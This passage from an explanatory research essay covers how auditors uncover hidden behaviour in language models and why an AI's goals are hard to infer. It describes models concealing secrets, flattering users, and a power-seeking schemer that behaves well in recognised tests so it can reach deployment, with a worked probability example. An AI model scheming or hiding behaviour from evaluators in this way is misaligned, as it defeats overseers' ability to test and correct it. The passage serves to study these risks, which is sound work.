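The three best tools work from outside the model by getting it to produce text in unusual ways. Sheshadri and colleagues took two of the underlying techniques from a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues. The idea is that a model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it in another role.

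Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity helped on some models but not others. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Even a tool that turned up accurate clues did not always help, because the investigator sometimes used it too little or could not tell the clues from noise.

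The study also shows that similar behaviour can be easier or harder to uncover depending on how the model acquired it. With the raw-text tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations.

These experiments are an encouraging sign that researchers can find things a model conceals, but they are less informative about its goals. An investigator who correctly reports that a model flatters its users has identified a behaviour without establishing the reason for it. The model might flatter because flattery earned reward in training, or because it is pursuing some further end, and a correct guess on AuditBench does not distinguish between the two explanations.

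### Where the analogy breaks down

Goals are much vaguer than orbits. An observer could say exactly which shapes of Venus would contradict Ptolemy, but no one can tell from the goal "move right" how far the agent should detour for a coin. If it occasionally made a short detour, an observer could explain this as a mistake or as a second, weaker goal.

The vagueness is worse for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can safely guess an animal's main drives, such as feeding and fleeing, but have no such list for a language model. We are often unsure of its beliefs as well, so an explanation based on its goals and beliefs has two unknowns. Conversation offers few ways to check, because a model that only talks takes no other actions that we could compare with its words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness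 in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism that methods for measuring goal-directedness falter when goals are coarse or underspecified.

Venus certainly had a path, but it is not obvious that an AI system has beliefs or goals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for beliefs by inferring a single degree of belief from a model's answers and using it to predict the model's answers to new prompts. This worked well for highly capable models, which is some reason to take talk of their beliefs seriously, but it does not show that they have stable goals.

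Langosco and colleagues made goal hypotheses precise in a very small environment. They placed an agent on a grid, treated every square it could reach as a possible goal, and calculated whether its path looked more like the pursuit of one of these goals or like a fixed routine. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that kept going to the goal's old location and about 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that it is hard to say in advance how probable each goal is.

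Experimenters can intervene on the system they study, which astronomers could not do with Venus. Anyone with the code can move the coin or change the training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to go after it anywhere. But retraining produces a different agent, so the new agent's success does not show what the original was pursuing.

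Some interventions are also too dangerous for any responsible researcher to try. For example, the most direct way to find out whether a powerful AI system would seize control is to give it a real chance to do so.

Unlike Venus, which showed the same phases whether or not anyone was looking, an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. The follow-up post on the behavioral selection model describes a power-seeking AI that behaves well in training so that it will reach deployment, where there is more to gain. The hypotheses that an AI is safe and that it is scheming in this way both predict good behaviour in a test it recognises, so good behaviour there can't distinguish between them.

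A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is a schemer, and that a schemer would recognise 95% of tests and misbehave in the rest. One passed test reduces the 10% to about 9.5%. Twenty passed tests reduce it to about 4% if a schemer's chances of recognising each test are independent. If the same clue reveals that all twenty are tests, twenty passes are no stronger evidence than one. If a schemer would recognise every test, the probability stays at 10% no matter how many tests the system passes.
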